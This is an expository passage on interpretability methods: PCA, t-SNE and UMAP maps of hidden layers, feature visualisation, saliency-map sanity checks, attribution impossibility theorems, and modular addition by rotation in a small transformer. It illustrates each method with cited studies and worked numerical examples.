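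The four inputs to the two-unit network from earlier produce the hidden activations (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The first principal component is roughly 0.87·h1 + 0.48·h2, and it keeps 93% of the variance. Projected onto this line, the points land at −1.00, −0.12, −0.12 and 1.24. The projection shrinks the distance between (0, 0) and (1, 0) from 1 to 0.87, and the distance between (1, 0) and (2, 1) from 1.41 to 1.36.

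Projecting a layer onto its first two principal components can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it. Two dots far apart on a PCA map are therefore at least that far apart in the layer, but two dots that touch may be far apart in a direction the map leaves out. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the first two components may keep only a small share of the variance, so that share should be printed beside the map.

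### How t-SNE works

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. The program moves the dots until the neighbours on the map resemble the neighbours in the layer. It has no fixed formula that turns a list of numbers into a position.

It begins by turning distances in the layer into probabilities. If d_ij is the distance between points i and j, the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

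p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where the sum covers every point k except i. The number σ_i sets how far i's neighbourhood reaches. The program chooses it separately for each point to match a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of close neighbours a point should have. (Formally, the entropy of i's probabilities must equal the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity.) As a result, σ_i is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. The program then combines the two directions into one value for each pair, where n is the number of points:

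p_ij = [p(j | i) + p(i | j)] / 2n

On the map, the program uses a different curve. If m_ij is the distance between two dots, then

q_ij = (1 + m_ij²)^−1 / Σ (1 + m_kl²)^−1

where the sum covers all pairs of different dots. This curve has a heavier tail, meaning it falls more slowly with distance, and the tail explains much of the white space in t-SNE maps. Suppose σ_i is 1 and we ignore the sums. Two points at distance 1 in the layer have a similarity of 0.61, which the map matches at distance 0.8. Two points at distance 3 have a similarity of 0.011, which the map matches only at distance 9.4. A ratio of 3 to 1 has become almost 12 to 1.

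Finally, the program shifts the dots step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree:

KL = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

This formula penalizes separating close points more than it penalizes placing distant points together. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, close in the layer but far apart on the map, adds 0.23 to the total. A pair with the values reversed contributes −0.023. Placing distant points together raises the total only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a higher q for one pair leaves less for the others. The program also stops at any layout that small moves cannot improve, so a different starting layout can lead to a different map.

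### How UMAP differs

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), introduced in 2018, starts by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours. Every link gets a weight v between 0 and 1 that falls with distance, relative to the local spacing of points. The program gives each pair of dots a similar weight w based on their distance on the map, and it moves the dots to reduce the cross-entropy between the two:

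Σ [ v log(v / w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v) / (1 − w)) ]

The first term grows when the map separates linked points, and the second grows when it puts unlinked points together. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* describes UMAP as faster than t-SNE and arguably better at showing the overall structure. However, *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the starting layout strongly affects how faithful a map is. It also cites a recommendation to start both methods from a PCA map.

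Unlike a plot of individual coordinates, a map made with any of the three methods isn't affected by the arbitrary choice of axes. In their usual form, the methods depend only on the distances between points, and rotating a residual stream preserves those distances even though it changes nearly every coordinate.

### Patterns that come from the settings

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) tests what t-SNE maps can get wrong by running the program on artificial data with a known structure. In one test, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, but the two looked about the same size on the map. This happens because the choice of σ_i stretches crowded regions and shrinks sparse ones.

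In another test, three clusters had 50 points each, and one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this correctly, while lower values made the clusters look equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tested gave a good result. A further test used 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed dramatic apparent clusters.

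Rerunning the program is a useful check but can give false reassurance. Five runs on a knotted loop at perplexity 2 produced an unbroken circle twice and a different broken shape each of the other three times, while five runs at perplexity 50 produced the same picture each time. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) warns that on some datasets the maps are extremely stable even though they fit noise.

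### Which readings each map permits

Jeon and colleagues checked seven uses of these maps against earlier benchmarks and user studies. They judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for comparing distances, densities or the separation between labelled classes. The table combines their judgements with what follows from the formulas.

| Reading | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
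|---|---|---|
| These two inputs are neighbours | Unreliable, since a missing direction may separate them | Often roughly right, though rarely the exact neighbours |
| This input belongs to that cluster | Only if the clusters separate along the two axes | Usually, if the layer has well-separated clusters |
| Cluster A is closer to B than to C | A rough guide if the axes keep most of the variance | No |
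| This cluster is larger or denser | A rough guide, with the same condition | No |
| This input is far from everything else | Often | No |

The last row departs from Jeon and colleagues, whose outlier task includes spotting points that may or may not belong to a cluster. Bergam and colleagues studied points that lie far from all the others and concluded that t-SNE is the wrong tool for finding them. A point's neighbour probabilities must add up to 1 however remote it is, so t-SNE pulls it towards other points. They proved that in a large dataset, the gap between one dot and the rest cannot be much more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, whatever the data. In their experiments, the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 times that width. On a sample of financial data with 50 fraudulent users among 5,050, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with everyone else, while PCA kept most of them apart.

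### The elephant dispute

The most detailed measurements come from biology, where researchers map cells by the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the usual reduction to two dimensions. They scored the difference from 0 (the same neighbours) to 1 (no overlap), and the average was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells. The ranking of cell types by how close they were to one another also changed, with correlations of 0.4 or less between the rankings before and after.

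Chari and Pachter found many groups of three to eight cells at equal distances from each other, some tightly packed and others widely spaced. On the UMAP map, both kinds of group were scattered in the same way. In another test, two procedures for merging datasets mixed the cells about equally well in the full space, but on the UMAP map one result looked well mixed and the other unmixed. Anyone using maps to compare the layers of two networks could likewise see a difference that barely exists in the full space. When Chari and Pachter added uniformly random points to an existing UMAP map, the points took on a structure like that of the original cells.

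The best-known demonstration in "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" is a program that arranged cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. The paper concludes that such maps do more harm than good, even for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not aim to preserve. They measured neighbours instead. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps, more than 90% of neighbours had the same cell type, compared with under 62% for the elephant and PCA. The t-SNE and UMAP maps also kept more than 15% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, compared with under 5% for the elephant and PCA, though no method reached 40%. Because the cell-type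 labels came from clustering the same data, they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

Despite their opposing titles, both papers found that the maps lose most exact neighbours and distort distances, and both advise against calculating anything from positions on the map. The elephant argument fails because the elephant-shaped map destroys groups that t-SNE and UMAP keep. For a hidden layer, a map can reasonably suggest that French and English sentences form separate groups, but it is a poor guide to which sentence is closest to a given one.

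In Lause and colleagues' comparison, the silhouette score was far higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original data. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Lause and colleagues suggest that distances in the full space are less informative because it has too many dimensions, so preserving them may not be desirable. The maps could also be exaggerating the separation, which makes this result harder to interpret.

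### One map, many datasets

Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can exaggerate clusters without limit. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance shrinks each exponential in the formula for p(j | i) by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and the map stays the same.

Suppose all distances within two clusters are 1 and all distances between them are 2, which gives a silhouette score of 0.5. The squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to each gives 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. The score falls to about 0.015, which means the clusters are barely distinguishable, but t-SNE still draws them as the same well-separated groups.

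They also did this with real data. From measurements of 2,638 blood cells, they built an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters but a practically identical map. The order of distances was the same in both datasets, so each cell kept its nearest neighbours.

This property can be useful because random noise spread over many coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, which t-SNE then ignores. But we can't tell from the map alone whether t-SNE has filtered out noise or made a faint difference look large.

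When distances are nearly equal, small changes to the data can also change the map greatly. Bergam and colleagues altered the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by 1% or less and got very different maps. In another experiment, 400 points formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and adding one point at their overall average made the clusters disappear from the map. The added point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, much like the central input with a hundred neighbours, so it drew them all together.

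The effect also appeared in activations from the language model RoBERTa. Bergam and colleagues mapped 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, representing each article with 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 specially placed points halved the original articles' silhouette score on the map, but adding 1,100 distant outliers did not weaken the clusters. In preliminary tests, UMAP had similar problems, although a single added point affected it less.

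These results are consistent with the earlier proofs in t-SNE's favour. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) showed that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. Strong clusters in a layer should therefore appear on the map, but some of the clusters that appear there may be weak in the layer itself.

### Why the warnings have had little effect

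Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools and found that 44% gave no reason for choosing their projection method. They also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods, several of whom regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism". Jeon and colleagues blame a lack of training and think more warnings in academic papers will not help much.

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that scientists in the four domains it studied used simple linear methods such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. They often used the maps to confirm ideas as well as to find new ones, which increases the risk of seeing what they expected.

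De Bodt and colleagues defend the maps as tools for generating hypotheses, like microscopes. Their own maps have revealed clusters of retracted papers, and they cite others that revealed duplicated samples and wrong labels. In such cases, a misleading map does little harm because the researcher can check the data.

### Other ways to show a layer

Rauber and colleagues' training trails show how a layer changes during training. After each pass through the training data, the program makes a new map and connects each input's old and new positions. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the trails fan out from a jumbled centre into separate groups, though the 4s separate less well. The trails preserve the order of training and the identity of each input, but they also include the distortions of every map they connect. Utrecht University's page recommends training more on 4s, but an error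 count for each digit would be more direct evidence for doing so.

Topological summaries keep features such as the number of separate pieces and loops, but leave out positions. Persistent homology, the usual method, joins all points closer together than a chosen distance, then increases that distance. Twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 join into a ring at a distance of 0.52, and the ring fills in at 1.73. A loop that lasts over such a wide range is less likely to be noise. The method uses only the distances between points in the full space, so it doesn't flatten the layer.

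*On the hidden layer-to-layer topology of the representations of reality* (Gafvert, Grindrod and colleagues, 2024) applied this to an image classifier using 10,000 pictures. It also estimated how many dimensions the activations actually occupy by comparing each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

| Stage | Numbers per picture | Estimated dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3,072 | 32.4 |
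| End of first stack of layers | 65,536 | 93.5 |
| End of second stack | 32,768 | 67.0 |
| End of third stack | 16,384 | 44.9 |
| Averaging layer | 256 | 16.2 |
| Final output | 10 | 2.8 |

Flattening a layer into a map loses something at every stage of the network, but much more in the middle than at the end. Loops became less prominent in the early layers, where the estimated dimension rose. A chart of loops preserves information about distances but is hard to read because it doesn't show which pictures form each loop. Finding out whether a circle or curve has a role in the computation requires a separate test that changes the activations.

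A rotating view, which statisticians call a tour, shows a sequence of two-dimensional projections from changing angles. No frame lengthens a distance, and as four equidistant points turn in space, each of the six distances between them can appear at full length at some moment. A layer with 2,048 coordinates has too many angles to watch, since it has over two million pairs of coordinates even before counting combinations of them, so a viewer would normally rotate only the first few principal components.

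Sometimes the best alternative to a map is to measure distances in the full space and plot only the result. For the house numbers, a researcher could find each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the layer and count how many share its brightness pattern. If half the photographs are of each kind, a count near five suggests no effect, and a count near ten confirms the split. The result still depends on how distance is measured, because a few coordinates with very large values can outweigh all the others.

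### Checking a published map

A caption should name the method and its main settings, and for PCA the share of variance that the two axes keep. It also helps to show maps made with several perplexities or neighbour counts and several starting layouts. In *Stop Lying to Me*, Gamage, Cook and colleagues warn that different methods and settings can produce very different pictures of the same data, and they offer visual tools for choosing between the pictures. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes software that displays the distortion on the map itself.

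If an article's argument depends on the size of a cluster or the width of a gap in a t-SNE or UMAP map, it needs a measurement from the full space to support it. A comparison map also helps, either of the same network before training or of the same activations with each column shuffled. If the clusters appear there too, training did not create them. The house-number map needs this check because bright and dark backgrounds already differ in the raw pixels, and the network may simply not have removed that difference.

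Finally, the reader should find out where the colours came from. Chari and Pachter point out that common software uses the same list of neighbours both to sort cells into clusters and to draw the map. When the coloured clusters match the islands on the map, the agreement is not independent evidence for either.

### What the colours add

The colours on a map are not in the activations but are added by someone who chooses a list of categories, such as ten digits, and colours each dot by category. A viewer then sees how well the layer matches those categories, and a grouping that cuts across them can look like noise or a failure to learn. So a map can be centred on human categories even when nothing in it suggests a person.

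Colours can also make a category look more natural than the data justify. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes how a project to sequence the genomes of a million American volunteers drew criticism for a UMAP map coloured by self-reported race. The sharp clusters were an artefact of UMAP, but readers could not tell that from the picture.

People noticed the brightness split because it divided each colour into two islands and because they already have a word for brightness. If a layer grouped photographs by a property that has no name, the map might still show islands, but nobody would know how to label them. A researcher can make such groups easier to notice by first plotting every dot in grey and examining the inputs in each clump before choosing labels. Even then, the map covers only the inputs people chose, so a map made from photographs of digits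 cannot show how the layer responds to anything else.

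## Do images made from a network's responses explain what it does?

Feature visualisation synthesises a new image to activate a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. Unlike a map, it does not need a collection of inputs. In an example by Fabian Offert that UC Santa Barbara describes, the image for a unit that responds to bees emphasises alternating yellow and dark stripes.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an existing picture that supposedly matter most to the network's output. Both kinds of image depend on the maker's choice of method as well as on the network's responses, so they are less direct evidence of how the network works than they can seem.

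### Searching for the strongest response

Feature visualisation looks for an input x that makes a unit's activation f(x) as large as possible. Nobody can try every image, so a program usually starts from random noise. It calculates how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

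The number η sets the size of each step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that training works in a similar way but adjusts the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The search can stop at a local peak, an image that no small change improves, even if a very different image would activate the unit more.

An image for the two-unit network from earlier has two pixels, x1 and x2, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The units h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) are both highest when the two pixels are white. The image that maximizes h1 is therefore the same as the one that maximizes h2, although an image with one white and one black pixel activates h1 and leaves h2 at zero.

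In a real image classifier, this plain search tends to produce images that look like noise. Researchers therefore maximise

f(x) − λ · R(x)

where R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

### What the penalty adds

A simple penalty on bright pixels, R = x1² + x2², shows the effect. If λ is 0.25, the best image for both h1 and h2 is still two white pixels. If λ is 1, the best image for h1 is two mid-grey pixels, and the best image for h2 is black, which does not activate h2. The weights are the same in every case, so the best image for each changes only because someone chose a different λ.

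Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009, and much of the work since has gone into such constraints. Google's DeepDream made the images famous in 2015. It could start from a photograph and exaggerate whatever a layer already responded to, so animals appeared in clouds. In *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert produced much clearer images. Their method shifts and rotates the image slightly at random during the search, which removes patterns that depend on exact pixel positions.

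In 2023, Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed a stronger constraint called MACO. It treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The search may change the phases but not the magnitudes. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO and claims that this keeps the result within the range of natural images. That claim is too strong, because scrambling a photograph's phases makes its subject unrecognisable without changing the magnitudes.

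Some recent work applies the search to the candidate features that sparse autoencoders find, with constraints that still reflect human expectations. *SALVE* (2025) penalises large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and transforms the image at random to "encourage the emergence of semantically meaningful patterns". *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), which studies images of patients' nerve cells, adds a penalty to promote dark backgrounds. A bright shape in one of its pictures may show what a feature responds to, but the black background partly results from the researchers' choice of penalty.

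*Perceptual bias and technical metapictures*, by Offert and Peter Bell, defines perceptual bias as the gap between how people expect a machine vision system to represent the visual world and how it does. In an unconstrained search, the gap shows up as noise. The constraints hide it by moving the image closer to what people expect, so the finished picture reflects the method's assumptions about images as well as the network.

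### A feather unit with a picture of a doughnut

A network may also respond differently to synthetic images and photographs, and a better penalty would not fix this. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the difference in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks in which a unit's picture has nothing to do with its response to photographs.

In one example, they added a unit A to the image classifier Inception-V1. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but feature visualisation produces a picture of a doughnut for it. The circuit uses one existing unit that responds to doughnuts (D), another that responds to feathers (F), and a small added classifier (E) that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Two intermediate units, B and C, switch between them:

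B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F + k·E − k)

A = B + C

The constant k must be at least as large as any activation of D or F. The table uses k = 10 and invented activations.

| Input | D (doughnut) | F (feather) | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic image, a little like both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

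In the last row, the search can raise A only by raising D, so the image gradually turns into a doughnut.

The classifier's task is easy because the images in the search look nothing like photographs at any step. It correctly classified 99.49% of images it had not been trained on. Geirhos and colleagues added the circuit to every unit in the last layer, so that the search produced another unit's picture for each one. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the pictures show the *Mona Lisa*.

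They also found a method that needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so an extra unit with a high enough threshold stays inactive for every photograph and switches on only during the search. Adding such units to another classifier, ResNet-50, made all 512 pictures for one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Both methods require someone to alter the network deliberately. A company could use them to hide what its model responds to, which is a serious problem for an outside auditor. But they do not show that the pictures mislead when nobody has tampered with the network.

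### Do ordinary networks treat the two kinds of image alike?

Geirhos and colleagues tested this with an unmodified Inception-V1. Each unit in its last layer stands for a known class, such as "cat". If the picture for the cat unit shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate the earlier layers in much the same way as a photograph of a cat.

They chose ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each, and measured the rank correlation between the network's activations for the pictures and for photographs. They rescaled the results so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, so the activations for a picture made for "cat" were about as similar to those for a cat photograph as the activations for a pizza photograph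 would be. The score rose in the last third.

Synthetic images are also unfamiliar to the network, and that alone might have produced this result. To check, the researchers used NINCO, a collection of photographs of classes that are not in the network's training data. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class still produced more similar activations than a synthetic image and a photograph did.

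The paper concludes that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, but its evidence supports a narrower claim because the test covered only one method, one network and the pictures for its output units. The correlation across a whole layer could also be low if the picture and the photograph shared only a few important units. Even so, anyone who says such a picture shows how the network recognises cats has to explain why most of the network responds to it so differently than to a photograph.

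### What the highest and lowest points leave open

Someone who knows where a function is highest may still know little about its other values. Suppose an observer of the two-pixel network knows that an output has its lowest value, 0, when both pixels are black and its highest value, 1, when both are white. The output could mean "both pixels are white" or "at least one pixel is white". If exactly one pixel is white, the output is 0 on the first reading and 1 on the second. A guess of 0.5 is off by 0.5 in either case, and any other guess is off by more in one of them.

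The theorem by Geirhos and colleagues generalises this example. It assumes that an observer knows the exact inputs that give the highest and lowest activation, along with both values, and uses a fixed rule to predict the activation for other inputs. For any function in certain broad classes, there is another function in the same class with the same extremes for which the rule's prediction on at least one input is wrong by at least half the distance between the highest and lowest values. An observer who sees no picture can guarantee an error no larger than that by always guessing the midpoint.

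| What the observer knows about the function | Can the extremes guarantee a good prediction? |
|---|---|
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise error | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere) | No, though the proven minimum error is smaller, a quarter of the range |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | Only whether a value is nearer the top or the bottom, and only if the rate is low |
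| It is a straight line with a single input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

For the first three kinds of function, the observer cannot even be sure whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest or lowest value.

The theorem is about worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't imply that an observer will usually be wrong about a trained network. Training may produce mostly units that behave as their pictures suggest. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, but they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce.

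### Can people predict a unit's response?

Experiments with people can test whether the pictures help. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked participants which of two photographs activated a unit of Inception-V1 more strongly. One photograph activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly. A unit here is a whole channel, which applies one small filter across the image. As a guide, participants saw either pictures made with the Distill method or real photographs that produced extreme activations in the same unit.

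The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% of the time with real photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The gap in accuracy was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, at 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. Units that looked especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than random ones, so an unlucky choice of units does not explain the low scores.

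Real photographs may have an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how a network handles natural images. This is reasonable, but a different test might favour synthetic pictures. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, for example, so a set of photographs may not show whether a unit responds to the eyes or the face. Olah and colleagues had argued that synthetic pictures separate the causes of a response from things that merely occur alongside them.

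Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other reduced it as little as possible. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy where the eyes are visible.

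| Help given to participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Nine photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred outside the important area | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The study recruited 323 people online and used 50 for each kind of help. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. A simple rule that ignored the unit and kept the photograph's main object uncovered was right 63% of the time. Synthetic pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even though the task was designed around the supposed strength of synthetic pictures.

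Networks larger than Inception-V1, which dates from 2014, have more room for separate features, so their units might be easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with nine networks. The largest had 89 million parameters, compared with 6.8 million for Inception-V1, and some had learned from 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

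Accuracy with real photographs was about 80% for every network, and no network was easier to interpret than Inception-V1. Synthetic pictures were consistently less helpful than photographs. The 80% figure is high partly because the test photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs with less extreme activations, accuracy dropped sharply.

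All these experiments measured how well people predict single units. Whether an explanation helps someone predict a whole system is a separate question.

### Saliency maps and the slope of an output

Feature visualisation describes a unit's response in general, while a saliency map concerns one output for one picture. The simplest kind of saliency map uses the same gradient as feature visualisation but leaves the picture unchanged. For each pixel, the program calculates how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the matching point on the map accordingly.

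A pixel's slope measures how sensitive the output is to that pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to the output. The two-unit network's output, h1 − 2·h2, is high when exactly one pixel is white. For a picture with pixels 0.9 and 0, brightening either pixel raises the output by the same amount, so both have a slope of 1 and the map gives the black pixel the same score as the bright one. For a picture with pixels 1 and 0.9, both slopes are −1, so brightening either pixel lowers the output. A map that shows only the size of the slopes would look identical for the two pictures.

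In larger networks, plain gradient maps often look noisy, so researchers developed methods that produce cleaner ones. One of these, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as it traces the output back through the layers. Its maps often outline the object in the photograph, but this does not by itself show that the network relied on that object.

### Does the map change when the network does?

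Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to test this impression. A network's weights store what it has learned, so a map that depicts what it has learned should change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. They randomised all the weights at once, then cumulatively, layer by layer from the output, and finally one layer at a time with the others left intact. After each change, they compared the new map with the original.

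Another test uses the same training procedure but shuffles the labels, so a photograph of a cat may be labelled "aeroplane". The network can only memorise these examples. If its maps look the same as those from a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't depend on the relation between pictures and labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, lists guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, among the methods that proved insensitive to the network's weights and training data. Their maps can look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in any photograph without recognising them.

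*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome also depends on the images. If an image contains one prominent object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, since there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the right object for each network and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

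The objection weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but methods still need to be tested. Researchers still use randomisation to check new ones. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, found that the maps for its image classifier, HiT, changed greatly when the weights were random, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test cannot establish this, because a map could depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

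### When contributions have to add up

Some methods divide an output into contributions from each part of the input instead of measuring slopes. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and co-authors proved a limit on such methods when they are complete and linear, as the popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and a reference output, such as the one for a black image. It is linear if the contributions for the sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each model. The proof also assumes that the models come from a class varied enough to behave in many different ways near the same input, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

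Under these assumptions, the contributions can be no better than random guessing for some questions about the model, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output. For example, suppose two models each take a one-pixel image and output 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when its brightness is 0.6. Completeness requires the pixel's contribution to be 1 in both cases. But the first model's output may still be rising at 0.6, while the second's may have peaked at 0.5 and be falling. An observer therefore can't tell from the contribution whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the output.

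A plain gradient map is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and in this example the sign of the slope gives the right answer. Bilodeau and co-authors recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitably altered inputs. Here, that means brightening the pixel and checking how the output changes.

### More realistic pictures or different networks

Olah and his colleagues recommended showing feature visualisations with real examples, and defenders of the method never claimed that the pictures were enough on their own. The 2021 experiment tested this combination and found that a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic pictures helped participants no more than either kind alone. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend always combining the pictures with other methods, including real examples, but warn that even this may be unreliable, because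 someone with access to a network can also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most.

Another reply is that better constraints would make the pictures more realistic, so the network would process them more like photographs. This could help with the similarity test, but it may also bring back the correlations that synthetic pictures were meant to remove. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to grass but its picture shows a realistic cow in a field, the picture would pass their test and still mislead an observer into thinking the unit responds to cows.

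*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) accepts that hand-designed constraints can introduce bias and proposes a new method, EnergyDPS, which it describes as lossless for units inside a network. Even a perfect picture of what a unit responds to most strongly would not show how it responds to other inputs. Pictures of sparse-autoencoder features may avoid mixing unrelated properties, but they too show only what activates a feature most. The work of 2025 and 2026 has therefore improved the choice of what to depict more clearly than it has answered the theorem.

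Changing the network is more promising in principle because the theorem allows reliable predictions for simple enough functions. In the 2023 experiment, synthetic pictures were substantially more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input than for the ordinary version, though photographs were still better. Geirhos and colleagues compared 84 units of Inception-V1 and found that people understood a unit somewhat better when the search for its picture began in a nearly straight line (an absolute correlation of 0.36). They call this result preliminary, and other measures of straightness showed no such relation.

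For now, they advise using feature visualisation to suggest explanations and other methods to confirm them. For example, Gabriel Goh applied feature visualisation to an existing network that sorted explicit pictures from harmless ones, and the images synthesised to look least explicit resembled cliffs and dams. These images prompted his guess about negative examples, but confirming it would require looking at the training data.

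## What shapes do a network's computations have?

A geometric description gives the shape that the activations for many inputs form in a hidden layer, such as a circle, and the operation that later layers apply to it, such as a rotation. A synthesised image, by contrast, shows one input that activates a unit strongly. Geometric descriptions don't need a human-like agent, because a sentence like "the activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle, and adding days rotates it" doesn't attribute knowledge or motives to the network.

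### Adding days on a circle

Weekday arithmetic is a convenient example because the days repeat. We can number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and place day k on a circle at the angle 2πk/7, which is k sevenths of a full turn. Adding b days then means turning by b sevenths of a full turn. Friday is day 4, so four days later is day 8, which is one place past a full turn and therefore the same as day 1, Tuesday.

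A network can carry out this turn with multiplication and addition. It can store an angle as two numbers, the cosine and the sine, and combine two angles with standard identities from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

Friday's point is (−0.90, −0.43), and a turn of four days has the same cosine and sine. The identities give (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday's point. To choose an answer, the network also needs a score for each candidate day c. A suitable score is

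cos(2π(a + b − c)/7)

where a is the starting day and b is the number of days to add. For a = 4 and b = 4, the scores are as follows.

| Candidate day c | Mon (0) | Tue (1) | Wed (2) | Thu (3) | Fri (4) | Sat (5) | Sun (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

Tuesday wins, and no separate step has to subtract 7 from 8, since a cosine has the same value after a full turn.

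### A small network that adds by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this method in a single-layer transformer trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these, and answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

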